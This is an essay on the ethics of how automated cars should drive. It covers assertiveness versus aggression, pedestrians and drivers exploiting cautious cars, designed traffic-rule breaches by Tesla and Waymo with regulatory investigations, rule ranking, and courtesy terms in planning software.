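Being predictable is a reason for a car to go when others expect it to, but not to take a gap that is too short. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark that tests software on driving encounters, includes a T-junction where the other driver is either committed to driving through or willing to brake. Software that always goes hits the committed drivers, and software that always stops causes a deadlock. The best policy is to yield to the committed driver and promptly take the gap that the other one offers. This policy is assertive, and it requires software that can tell the two kinds of driver apart.

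Pushing in can also make a car harder to predict. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a study of merging, one participant described the human-driven vehicles as normal and the automated ones as "aggressive, reckless", and others found certain vehicles difficult to read. These are a few people's impressions, but they are evidence against assuming that a more forceful car will seem more human.

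Passengers also have a claim to their own time. If a car at a four-way stop gives way to everyone who arrives after it, it gives away turns that belonged to its passenger. It is fair for the car to take those turns, but not anyone else's. Similarly, the people queueing behind can reasonably expect the car not to delay them needlessly, though this doesn't justify endangering an oncoming driver.

The most serious argument for matching human drivers is that people will die if nobody wants to ride in timid cars. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* reports a version of this worry from the transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball, who thinks that slow progress through city traffic may hamper the adoption of automated cars. He gives no number of lives in that account, but simple arithmetic shows how the argument works:

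injuries prevented = miles of human driving replaced × human injury rate × reduction in that rate

Suppose a timid fleet injures 85 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and a more assertive fleet injures 80 per cent fewer. The assertive fleet prevents more injuries if it replaces at least 7 per cent more miles of human driving. A small loss of safety per mile could therefore be worth accepting, and Waymo's injury rate did not visibly rise when its cars became more assertive, so there may be no such loss. If aggressive driving lowered the reduction to 60 per cent, the fleet would have to replace about 42 per cent more miles than the timid one to prevent as many injuries. Pushing into gaps that an assertive car leaves alone would have to attract all those extra riders. They would also have to be people who would otherwise have driven, because someone who switches from the bus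 to a robotaxi replaces hardly any human driving.

### A left turn with a queue behind

Take a car that has to turn left across dense traffic, with three cars waiting behind it. The turn takes four seconds. The earlier formula for randomly arriving traffic gives these average waits for the car at the front:

| Shortest gap the car accepts | Oncoming car every 4 seconds | Oncoming car every 2 seconds |
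|---|---|---|
| 4.5 seconds (aggressive) | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 7 seconds (assertive) | 12 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 12 seconds (defensive) | 64 seconds | 793 seconds |

With an oncoming car every four seconds, an assertive car turns 52 seconds sooner than a defensive one, and everyone behind it gains the same 52 seconds. An aggressive car gains only another 8. The price is that it will often turn into a gap shorter than seven seconds and put pressure on the oncoming driver. The share of its turns that do this is

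1 − e^(−(7 − 4.5)/4) ≈ 46 per cent

So almost all the time that a defensive car wastes can be recovered without aggression. If each of the four cars has one person in it, the remaining 8 seconds come to about 33 seconds of people's time, worth 18 cents at $20 an hour. At the $11.6 million value of a statistical life used earlier, aggression would cost more than it saves, even in purely financial terms, if it caused more than one extra death in 64 million turns. Counting injuries and frights would lower that threshold.

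The case for aggression gets stronger as the street gets busier. With an oncoming car every two seconds, the assertive car waits almost a minute and the aggressive car waits 12 seconds, so aggression saves the four people a combined three minutes. But the aggressive car also puts pressure on an oncoming driver in about 71 per cent of turns. A defensive car would wait more than 13 minutes, so in practice it would never turn.

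Human drivers waiting to turn across oncoming traffic edge forward until somebody lets them in. An automated car can do this too, and it is being assertive rather than aggressive as long as it doesn't block the lane and the oncoming driver could comfortably have refused. If nobody makes room, the car can drive straight on and take a longer route, which navigation software can often plan before the car joins the queue. The passenger loses a few minutes, but the people behind can move and no oncoming driver has to brake. If the queue forms every afternoon, the junction probably needs a traffic light, which is the city's decision.

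How automated cars drive on the main road also affects how long drivers on side roads wait to turn. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, put 114 people in a driving simulator and used the gaps they accepted at T-junctions to model larger flows of traffic. Drivers on the side road waited longest when recognisable automated cars followed the vehicle ahead at 1.5 seconds, and when automated cars followed at 3.5 seconds and made up a large share of the traffic. So a longer following distance does not necessarily help drivers waiting to join, although these results come from simulated traffic at one kind of junction.

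### Who should adapt to whom?

When we ask whether automated cars should drive like people, we assume that the cars must adapt. Nyholm and Smids suggest that a person in the car could instead help in some situations, or that human driving could become more like automated driving. In their example of a person helping, a branch lies in the road and the car would have to cross a double line to steer round it. A person can easily see whether this is safe. But they warn against giving people tasks that an average driver could not manage. This rules out relying on the passenger in many driverless taxis, who may be a child or asleep.

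Nyholm and Smids say that neither automated cars nor human drivers should adapt to the other by copying immoral or illegal driving. Their main example is speeding, which exposes people to far more risk than a democratic society agreed to when it set its speed limits. Widespread speeding therefore doesn't justify building cars that speed. Nyholm and Smids would rather change how people drive, by requiring speed limiters in new cars and fitting them to most old ones. An automated car joining a motorway would then not need to match speeding traffic. Its software would have a narrower range of human behaviour to predict, and drivers would have more time to make sense of an unfamiliar car.

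Some drivers will object that a speed limiter takes away their freedom. A Canadian truck driver who was ordered to use one won in court on these grounds, but another court overturned the ruling. Nyholm and Smids reply that drivers have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only their physical ability to do so. They also consider the objection that human dignity requires giving people the chance to obey the law for themselves. They answer that drivers would still have many other traffic rules to obey, and that protection from harm is also part of a dignified life.

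These replies are convincing for speeding, because the law sets a numerical limit and a device can enforce it. But they do not apply to most aggressive driving. No device can make a person wait for a reasonable gap before turning left, and a driver who never exceeds the limit can still tailgate. Until speed limiters are common, engineers will also have to design automated cars for roads where people speed.

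Another option is to keep automated cars and human drivers on different roads or in different lanes. Nyholm and Smids, who mention this only in a footnote, say it would solve the problem of coordination, but many places don't have the space, and people will want to use their cars everywhere. In the Justice Everywhere interview, Himmelreich also opposes separate lanes, and he rejects the idea that cyclists should carry transponders so that automated cars can detect them. He compares this to a clothes shop telling its customers to lose weight. A speed limiter also makes people adapt to machines, but it restrains a driver who is endangering others. It is fair to ask much more of that driver than of a cyclist, whom a transponder would make responsible for a danger that the car brings.

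### What happens if a car always yields?

Other road users may take advantage of a car that never puts pressure on them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians and drivers play a milder version whenever both want the same piece of road.

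The table shows an invented case. Each cell gives the pedestrian's outcome first and the car passenger's second, both in seconds. Soni and Fox (2026) also measure outcomes in seconds in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, since people can say how much time they would give up to avoid something bad.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −6 | −1,000,000, −1,000 |
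| Pedestrian waits | −6, −6 | −6, 0 |

If the car is certain to yield, stepping out costs the pedestrian nothing and waiting costs six seconds, so the pedestrian should always step out. Now suppose that a driver fails to yield with probability p. Stepping out costs the pedestrian 1,000,000 × p seconds on average, so it is better than waiting only if

p < 6 / 1,000,000

A pedestrian who thinks that more than six drivers in a million are drunk, distracted or malicious will therefore wait. Pedestrians yield to human drivers partly because of this fear. In his summary of the research, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians on most streets give way even where they have the right of way. He imagines a future in which they cross Manhattan's streets at will because the cars obey the law and have no drunk drivers. In the paper itself, he wrote that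 for passengers this would be like driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Braking distance limits how much pedestrians can rely on careful cars to stop for them. Under firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and about 19 metres from 50, even if it reacts instantly. It will hit someone who steps out closer than that, however considerate its software is. Millard-Ball accepts this, since the pedestrians he describes cross safely only where the car has room to brake. So people still have a good reason to wait on faster roads, even when cars are careful.

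### Evidence that people take advantage

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch field test in which 18 drivers watched a car approach and signalled by hand the last moment at which they would pull out in front of it. On some runs the car had a fake sensor on its roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving". The participants accepted significantly smaller gaps on those runs, although the same professional driver drove the same way every time. They were responding to what they believed about automated cars, so a fleet that became more assertive might not deter people much from pulling out until its reputation changed. The sample was small, however, and signalling a turn by hand is easier than making one.

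*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used traffic recorded by Waymo's cars to compare 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver, and a similar difference remained between vehicles at similar speeds. But gaps of less than 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of a Waymo, at 9 per cent against 14 per cent.

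Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. Drivers may be exploiting a car that yields, or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap in front of it is safe. They count the higher relative speed of the cars cutting in as a sign of exploitation. By their definition, though, a higher relative speed means that the car cutting in was moving faster than the Waymo behind it, so the gap was growing and a short one was less dangerous. The Waymos also kept longer following distances, which may have encouraged drivers to move in. The recordings show that people behave differently around these cars but give little evidence of their motives.

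### Should a car make threats?

Soni and Fox would solve the problem by giving the car a credible threat. In their model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose between a fast and a slow speed. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to. The small remaining chance that the car will keep going gives the pedestrian a reason to yield. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat need not be a collision, because coming uncomfortably close to someone also penalizes them.

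They tested this with a small vehicle that carried a passenger at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times, taking short steps that slowed them to a similar degree. The pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts. The model fitted their choices best when it treated a conflict in which neither side yielded as no worse than a three-second delay. Being run over is much worse than that, so the participants were probably avoiding discomfort, or they trusted the person on board to stop the vehicle. That person had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted deliberately testing the safety system and said they would have been less aggressive without it. This behaviour matches the game's prediction for a car that people know will stop, but the artificial speeds make the experiment a poor guide to a real street.

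The proposal is morally problematic because a threat works only if the car sometimes carries it out. If the threat is a collision, the developer has to program the car to hit someone occasionally. That would be a deliberate choice, unlike the mistake of a human driver who fails to stop out of inattention. Near misses are less harmful, but they have to be much more frequent. If a fright is as bad for a pedestrian as losing 30 seconds, then in the example above, waiting becomes the better choice only when the car frightens more than one in five of the people who step out. This is aggressive driving by definition, because the car gains priority by putting pressure on people.

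A car can defend its place without threats. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) proposes a cruise control that proactively protects the car's right of way, and tests it in simulation on conservative and aggressive drivers. Whether such a system is acceptable depends on its timing. It is assertive if it closes an unnecessarily long gap before anyone starts to move over, provided that it keeps a safe distance, but speeding up once another driver is moving across creates the danger it was supposed to prevent. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated cars should vary their behaviour slightly so that people find them harder to exploit. That would weaken one of the main arguments for making the cars assertive, which is that it makes them predictable.

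### Is it wrong to exploit a cautious car?

Someone who steps in front of an automated car can wrong the people inside and behind it, though not the machine itself. It matters who had priority. At many crossings, pedestrians have the right of way but give it up out of fear. If they stop giving way because automated cars reliably stop for them, they are only taking what the law had already granted them. The passenger loses six seconds but had no real claim to them, and the change is a welcome gain for pedestrians.

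Where pedestrians have no right of way, stepping out in front of an automated car usually delays others but doesn't wrong them. Scientific American predicts that pedestrians will grow bolder even there. In the example, the pedestrian saves six seconds and the passenger loses six. If the taxi is empty, nobody in it is delayed, but if a bus with 40 passengers is stuck behind it, they lose a total of four minutes. Stepping out is wrong when it forces the car to brake hard, because that can injure the passenger or cause the driver behind to crash.

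Drivers who cut in are harder to defend than pedestrians. They pressure others into giving up priority, which is exactly the objection to aggressive driving, and the other car's caution doesn't excuse it. Millard-Ball adds that automated cars might learn to cut in front of each other, since each could rely on the other to brake. Developers would then be exploiting the caution of one another's cars, to the detriment of everyone in the traffic behind, and they could prevent this by agreeing on a common standard.

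Millard-Ball describes two ways planners might respond to what pedestrians gain from less aggressive cars. They could keep traffic moving by removing crossings, fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers more strictly. Or they could create more pedestrian streets and have taxis drop passengers at the edge of busy shopping districts. Fences would undo the pedestrians' gains, mainly to save passengers time. A city could still have good reasons to put fences along a fast road with many buses. Residents could object before it did, but they would have no such chance if a developer got the same result by making its cars more frightening.

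## May an automated car break traffic rules as people do?

Many drivers break a traffic rule on an ordinary trip, and usually nobody minds. Whether an automated car may do the same depends on why it would break the rule. A violation is necessary when the car cannot reasonably go on without it, as when a truck blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line. A violation is customary when the car could easily obey but most drivers don't, as with speeding in fast traffic or rolling through a stop sign. A violation is accidental when the car misreads the situation, as when it misses a red light.

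### Which breaches may a developer design in?

Necessary breaches are the easiest to defend, though a passenger's hurry does not make a breach necessary. A solid line is meant to keep drivers from meeting oncoming traffic, and a car can still avoid that by waiting until the lane is clear and then crossing slowly. Some such crossings are legal. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and safe. Where the law has no such exception, a developer can still justify the manoeuvre if the obstruction is likely to last, there is no lawful route that is only slightly slower, and oncoming drivers keep their priority.

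Customary breaches are harder to justify, because people use traffic rules to predict what strangers will do. A pedestrian at a stop sign knows only that the approaching driver has to stop. People also base predictions on custom, and on a fast motorway this may be more accurate than relying on the posted limit. But customs vary from town to town, and people learn them mostly by driving, so a child or a visitor may know only the rule.

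When engineers program a car to break a traffic rule, the breach becomes a policy for the whole fleet, so they can't excuse it as a lapse the way a driver can after rolling through a stop sign on a bad day. Planning the breach also has advantages, because engineers can restrict it to safe conditions and regulators can inspect those conditions. A breach is therefore not wrong just because it is deliberate, but because it is deliberate, the developer owes a justification that would satisfy the people it endangers.

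Developers influence how often an automated car breaks traffic rules by accident, even though they don't design it to. They decide what the car does when it can't reliably detect whether a light is red, and whether it keeps driving in places where they know it makes mistakes.

### Does obeying the speed limit make traffic more dangerous?

The strongest argument for letting automated cars break the rules people customarily break concerns speed limits. If everyone else is speeding, a car that keeps to the limit forces other drivers to brake or go round it. Tesla relied on a similar idea when it asked for its system to be allowed to exceed the limit in Europe to match the surrounding traffic.

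Suppose that the limit on a motorway is 55 miles per hour and that traffic in the next lane moves at 65, with 20 vehicles to the mile. The number of vehicles that pass a car driving at the limit is

20 × (65 − 55) = 200 per hour

The car is passed between three and four times for every mile it drives. If it matched the speed of the vehicles in that lane, none of them would pass it. Each pass gives somebody a chance to change lanes badly, so the worry has a real basis.

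The severity of the crashes, however, favours obeying the limit. If a driver doing 65 hits a car doing 55 from behind without braking, and the two cars weigh the same, each changes speed by about 5 miles per hour. But a car that matches the traffic at 65 and then hits a barrier or a stationary queue has 40 per cent more energy than it would at 55, because energy grows with the square of speed. Obeying the limit on a motorway may therefore mean more frequent mild crashes and fewer severe ones. The arithmetic covers passes rather than crashes, so it can't show which effect is larger.

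On a city street the argument is much weaker. Take a limit of 25 miles per hour and traffic that moves at 35. If a child steps out at a distance where a car doing 25 can just stop, a car braking equally hard from 35 will still be travelling at

√(35² − 25²) ≈ 24 miles per hour

when it reaches the child. This leaves out reaction time, which makes the faster car's position worse. Nor did Waymo's cautious cars attract extra rear-end crashes, although their record does not isolate the effect of speed.

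The argument also assumes that the speed of traffic is fixed. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to the limit holds everyone behind it to the limit. Some of those drivers will tailgate or overtake dangerously, but people crossing the street benefit from every car that slows down. A large fleet that matches the surrounding traffic instead helps keep that traffic fast.

So the argument supports only a narrow exception to the speed limit. A car joining a fast motorway may need to exceed the limit for a few seconds to merge safely, and the exception ends when the car has merged and can move to the slowest lane.

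### Breaches that Tesla designed

Tesla deliberately programmed some of its cars to roll through stop signs, as human drivers often do. It introduced the function in October 2020 in a test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. Tesla's later recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), says the function let a car drive at up to 5.6 miles per hour through a junction where every road has a stop sign, without first stopping. The car did this only if the driver had enabled the function, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise, it stopped.

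The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, met with Tesla twice in January 2022. Tesla then agreed to disable the rolling-stop function in 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes that the function had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

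Musk had a point that the risk was small. From 5.6 miles per hour, firm braking stops a car in about 60 centimetres, and few people check so many conditions before rolling through a stop sign. But the conditions about other road users depended on what the car had detected, so if it missed a cyclist, it would keep rolling. A full stop protects that cyclist because the car stops whether or not it has detected anyone, and the stop gives the cyclist time to see the car. Rolling through removed this protection to save the people in the car a second or two.

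A year later NHTSA asked Tesla for another recall, of 362,758 cars. Tesla's notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), says the software could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" by going through a junction late in a yellow light, stopping too briefly at an empty stop sign, failing to adjust speed properly where the limit changed, or driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but made the recall anyway. It knew of no injuries. The notice attributes the speed problem partly to an offset that the driver could set, which was a design choice. It doesn't establish whether the other three problems were choices or mistakes. It also doesn't separate law from custom, although a long stop at an empty junction obeys the law and may well break local custom.

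In October 2025 Tesla introduced a faster driving profile called "Mad Max". Social media posts claimed that cars using it could exceed posted speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information, as Shepardson reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (2025). Tesla had reposted a description of the profile as weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace", along with the line "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

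If the posts were accurate, Tesla designed its cars to break traffic rules as people customarily do. NHTSA said that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The driver would therefore get the speeding ticket, but can choose only among profiles whose behavior Tesla has set. By offering a profile for people who are running late, Tesla also treats hurry as an excuse for speeding.

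### Red lights and school zones

The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports describe cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction against a red light. Some of the cars had apparently come to a complete stop before setting off.

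These incidents look like failures to recognise a situation. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This clustering suggests that the software had trouble reading a signal there, since a policy of running red lights would hardly concentrate incidents at one junction. The incidents are still allegations, and NHTSA has not found a defect.

Tesla's answer to such errors is that the driver must supervise, so NHTSA is examining whether the car's unexpected moves leave the driver enough time to intervene. A driver can notice that the car is speeding and slow it down, but one whose car has stopped at a red light has little reason to expect it to pull out. Musk has also weakened the case for relying on supervision. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state, but when Musk was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while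 using the system, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

The investigation has moved slowly. By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports that companies must file after certain crashes, and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a long list of questions for Tesla, covers signals, lane use and railway crossings but not speeding or "Mad Max". In January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The records came from a keyword search and were not confirmed violations. A second NHTSA memo with the same title gave Tesla until 17 April 2026 to finish its account of each crash, including whether an attentive driver could have intervened. A Digital Trends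 timeline that runs to mid-October 2026 records no outcome, though it notes that NHTSA advanced a separate inquiry in March into how the system performs in poor visibility.

A newer complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which have no supervising driver to correct them. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones, where a lower limit applies while children come and go. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 cars, and lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate, and Electrek's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) reports that it has until about 21 January 2027 to do so.

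Even if the videos are accurate, they may not show why a car exceeded the limit. It might have failed to detect that the lower limit was in force, which would call for better recognition, or it might have read the sign correctly and kept pace with the traffic, which would call for a different target.

Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla, while seeking approval in Europe, has promised that its cars will not exceed speed limits by more than 10 per cent. Such a promise caps speeding but also implies that some speeding is acceptable. If the allowance applied in a 30 km/h school zone, a car could do 33. It would still be moving at about 14 km/h at the point where a car braking from 30 would have stopped.

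### Waymo and the school buses

Most of Waymo's reported violations look like mistakes. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and stopped it, but there was no driver to ticket. It is unclear from the turn alone whether the software missed a sign or had learned to make illegal turns as people do.

The school-bus cases are more serious. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that shows its stop signals, because children may be crossing. After a media report that a Waymo failed to do this in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Texas officials then counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).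 In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars.

The company's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), says that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. So the cars had generally responded to the bus but misjudged when they could go. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the problem to software released from 20 August 2025 and dates the corrected release to 5 November.

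The violations continued after the recall. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman writes that the recall "failed to fully address the issue". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining two incidents from January 2026. In one, according to The Star, a Waymo stopped for a bus, but other vehicles then drove past, which prompted the car to query a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the Waymo passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It later added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed a school bus while children were boarding, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

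The assistant made the final mistake, but the car sent its question because it treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the rule. That is often sensible, because a line of cars moving through a junction suggests that the light is green. It is dangerous at a school bus, where the drivers who go past may be breaking the law. A car that learns from traffic in this way can accidentally break a rule because people routinely break it.

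Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, accepted that the cars' behaviour "should be better". He also cited their low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported, but that rate is little evidence of how safely they behave around school buses, because such encounters make up a tiny part of their driving. Even if none of the 19 passes hurt anyone, that would be weak evidence that they were safe. If each pass had a one per cent chance of injuring a child, 19 passes would still injure no children about 83 per cent of the time.

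The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law. The first few times the cars passed loading school buses were accidents. Once a company knows that its cars sometimes do this, sending them to the same streets at the same hours is a decision that it has to justify like any designed breach. Keeping the cars away from schools for an hour or two a day would have removed a danger to children that the company had not yet managed to fix, and the lost trips and delays for some families would have been modest harms in comparison.

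The same issue arose later when a Waymo tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. The car probably failed to recognize what the police were doing. But Jalopnik calls such roadblocks "a pretty common situation in California", so the company could have anticipated them before it sent its cars onto the freeway.

### Ranking the rules

A developer who wants to allow necessary breaches but not customary ones can rank the rules. The planning software scores each possible manoeuvre by how badly it violates each rule. It compares the scores on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. The car therefore breaks a lower rule when it conflicts with a higher one, but no amount of saved time can justify breaking a rule that ranks above saving time. Under the weighted sums described earlier, avoiding a large enough delay could outweigh any breach.

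In a hypothetical case, a delivery truck blocks the lane beside a solid line and will stay there for two minutes. The rules run from most important on the left to least important on the right, and a lower score is better.

| Manoeuvre | Forces an oncoming driver to brake | Seconds stuck beyond a limit of 30 | Crosses the solid line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
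| Cross when the other lane is clear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Wait for the truck to leave | 0 | 90 | 0 | 120 |

The first rule eliminates crossing immediately, and the second eliminates waiting, so the car crosses when the lane is clear. If the truck were going to leave in 20 seconds, waiting would violate none of the first three rules, so the car would wait. It would also stay behind a slow tractor, because a car that is still moving isn't stuck.

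The second rule contains most of the ethical judgment in this example. Without it, the car would wait behind the truck for as long as the truck stayed, since no delay could justify crossing the solid line. If the designer instead ranked avoiding delay above obeying the solid line, the car would cross it to save one second. The 30-second limit avoids both results, but it is another number that someone has to choose, and the ranking doesn't help them choose it.

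Ranking also works badly with risk. Two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly equal risk, so if the highest rule is to minimise risk, the second rule will almost never affect the software's choice. A designer might tell the software to ignore small differences, but this can make its choices circular. Suppose manoeuvres A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and delays of 30, 20 and 10 seconds, and the software ignores differences in risk of less than 1. It chooses B over A and C over B because they are faster, but A over C because A is safer. Treating every risk below a fixed cap as equal avoids the circle but brings back the problem of choosing the cap.

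Traffic law also doesn't fully rank the duties it imposes. Drivers must make way for an ambulance and must stay put for a loading school bus, and sometimes both duties apply at once. Waymo wrote in its recall notice that it designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles. If that feature contributed to the early departures, the cars may have applied a sound rule in the wrong situation. A designer can rank stopping for the bus above making way for the ambulance, since a child in the road could die in the next few seconds, but the ranking protects the child only if the car detects that the bus is still loading.

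## How should cars and robots treat the people around them?

Traffic law leaves many small courtesies up to drivers. A driver with priority may slow down to let somebody in, but usually doesn't have to. If engineers want a car to do this, they have to include other people's gains and losses in its reward function and decide how much they count.

### How much does another driver's time count?

Psychologists use a measure called social value orientation to describe how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's. It is an angle, φ, and engineers have built it into planning software:

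value of an action = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

Suppose another driver wants to merge in front of an automated car on a motorway. Yielding delays the car by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 5. The car yields if 5 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ, which means tan φ is above 0.6, or φ is above about 31 degrees. The table shows when a car with each of the four standard orientations would accept a 3-second delay.

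| Orientation | φ | Weight on own time | Weight on the other's time | Gives up 3 seconds if the other driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | loses more than 3 seconds |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | (never) |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | saves more than 3 seconds |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | saves any time at all |

A prosocial car minimises the total time lost. Above 45 degrees, a car may give up more of its passengers' time than the other driver gains. According to *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), the best angle for traffic as a whole lies between egoism and altruism.

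*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises using a single angle. An angle records only the balance between two concerns, so it can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about himself, from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody. Drivers also can't usually tell where strangers are going, so they can realistically consider a stranger's safety and comfort but not their hidden goals. In the merge, the car's software can predict that yielding will spare the other driver from braking hard, but not whether five seconds matter to them.

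Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used the angle to predict what human drivers would do. Their software calculates how a driver would move at each of several angles and picks the angle whose predicted path best matches the driver's actual one. They tested it on 92 merges recorded on an American highway. Compared with a baseline model that treated other cars as moving obstacles, a model of purely selfish drivers who respond to one another reduced the prediction error by 5 per cent. Giving each driver a fixed angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent.

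These results suggest that drivers take each other into account, although an adjustable angle also gives a model more freedom to fit whatever people do. It is more doubtful that the angle measures a driver's character. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic, then prosocial three seconds later when he dropped back, then egoistic again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others, but this may be because they had to leave the slip road. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) states that researchers still lack a measure of social preference that works across driving situations.

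Schwarting and colleagues also suggest that a user could set the car's own angle, or the software could change it to suit the situation, "such as becoming more competitive during merging". A negative angle is hard to defend, because a car set to −45 degrees would give up 4 seconds to make another driver lose 5. A car can merge firmly without a negative angle, since even an egoistic car takes a gap when doing so is safe and saves time.

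Software that recognises considerate drivers can also take advantage of them. In a simulated left turn, Schwarting's automated car waits for two egoistic drivers to pass and turns when an altruistic third driver slows down. This is fine if the third driver has chosen to let it in. But if the car pulls out because it predicts that this driver will brake, it forces them to brake because they are considerate. Schwarting and colleagues cite research in which about half of people are prosocial. If automated cars cut in only on that half, considerate drivers will have to brake about twice as often as they would if the cars chose at random, and some may stop being considerate. A designer can avoid this by having the car wait until a driver offers to let it in, for example by slowing down.

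### Inconvenience compared with what?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that automated cars were becoming more aggressive as their software got better at predicting people. If the software can work out that a human driver will brake when the car cuts in, then cutting in becomes a safe way to save time. Sun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the inconvenience that the car causes:

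cost = own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − baseline cost)

The baseline is the other driver's cost in some alternative situation, and λ is the weight on courtesy. In simulated lane changes, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap in front of the human driver or merged behind. If the baseline is a road without the automated car, this penalty leads to the same decision in the earlier merge as the angle does. The car yields if 5λ is greater than 3, which means λ must be greater than 0.6, the tangent of 31 degrees.

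Sun and colleagues compared three baselines in a simulation where a human driver is turning right onto a road as an automated car approaches from the left. In the first, the automated car isn't there. In the second, it does everything it can to help the human driver. In the third, it keeps doing what it was already doing.

Suppose that braking would delay the automated car by 3 seconds and save the turning driver a 5-second wait. With either of the first two baselines, the driver would not have waited, so going first incurs a penalty of 5λ. A car with a λ of 1 therefore brakes. With the third baseline, the driver would have waited 5 seconds anyway, so the penalty is zero and the car goes first even if λ is a million. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a very large weight on courtesy and still sell a car that never gives way in this situation.

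Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what other people are entitled to. Under the first baseline, the car's passengers have no claim to the road, because any delay their presence causes others counts as an inconvenience. The third treats whatever the car was doing as its right, which is reasonable if the turning driver has a give-way sign, but not if the car was speeding. The software also resets this baseline at every step, a tenth of a second in the simulations, so a car that has started accelerating into somebody's gap incurs no penalty for continuing.

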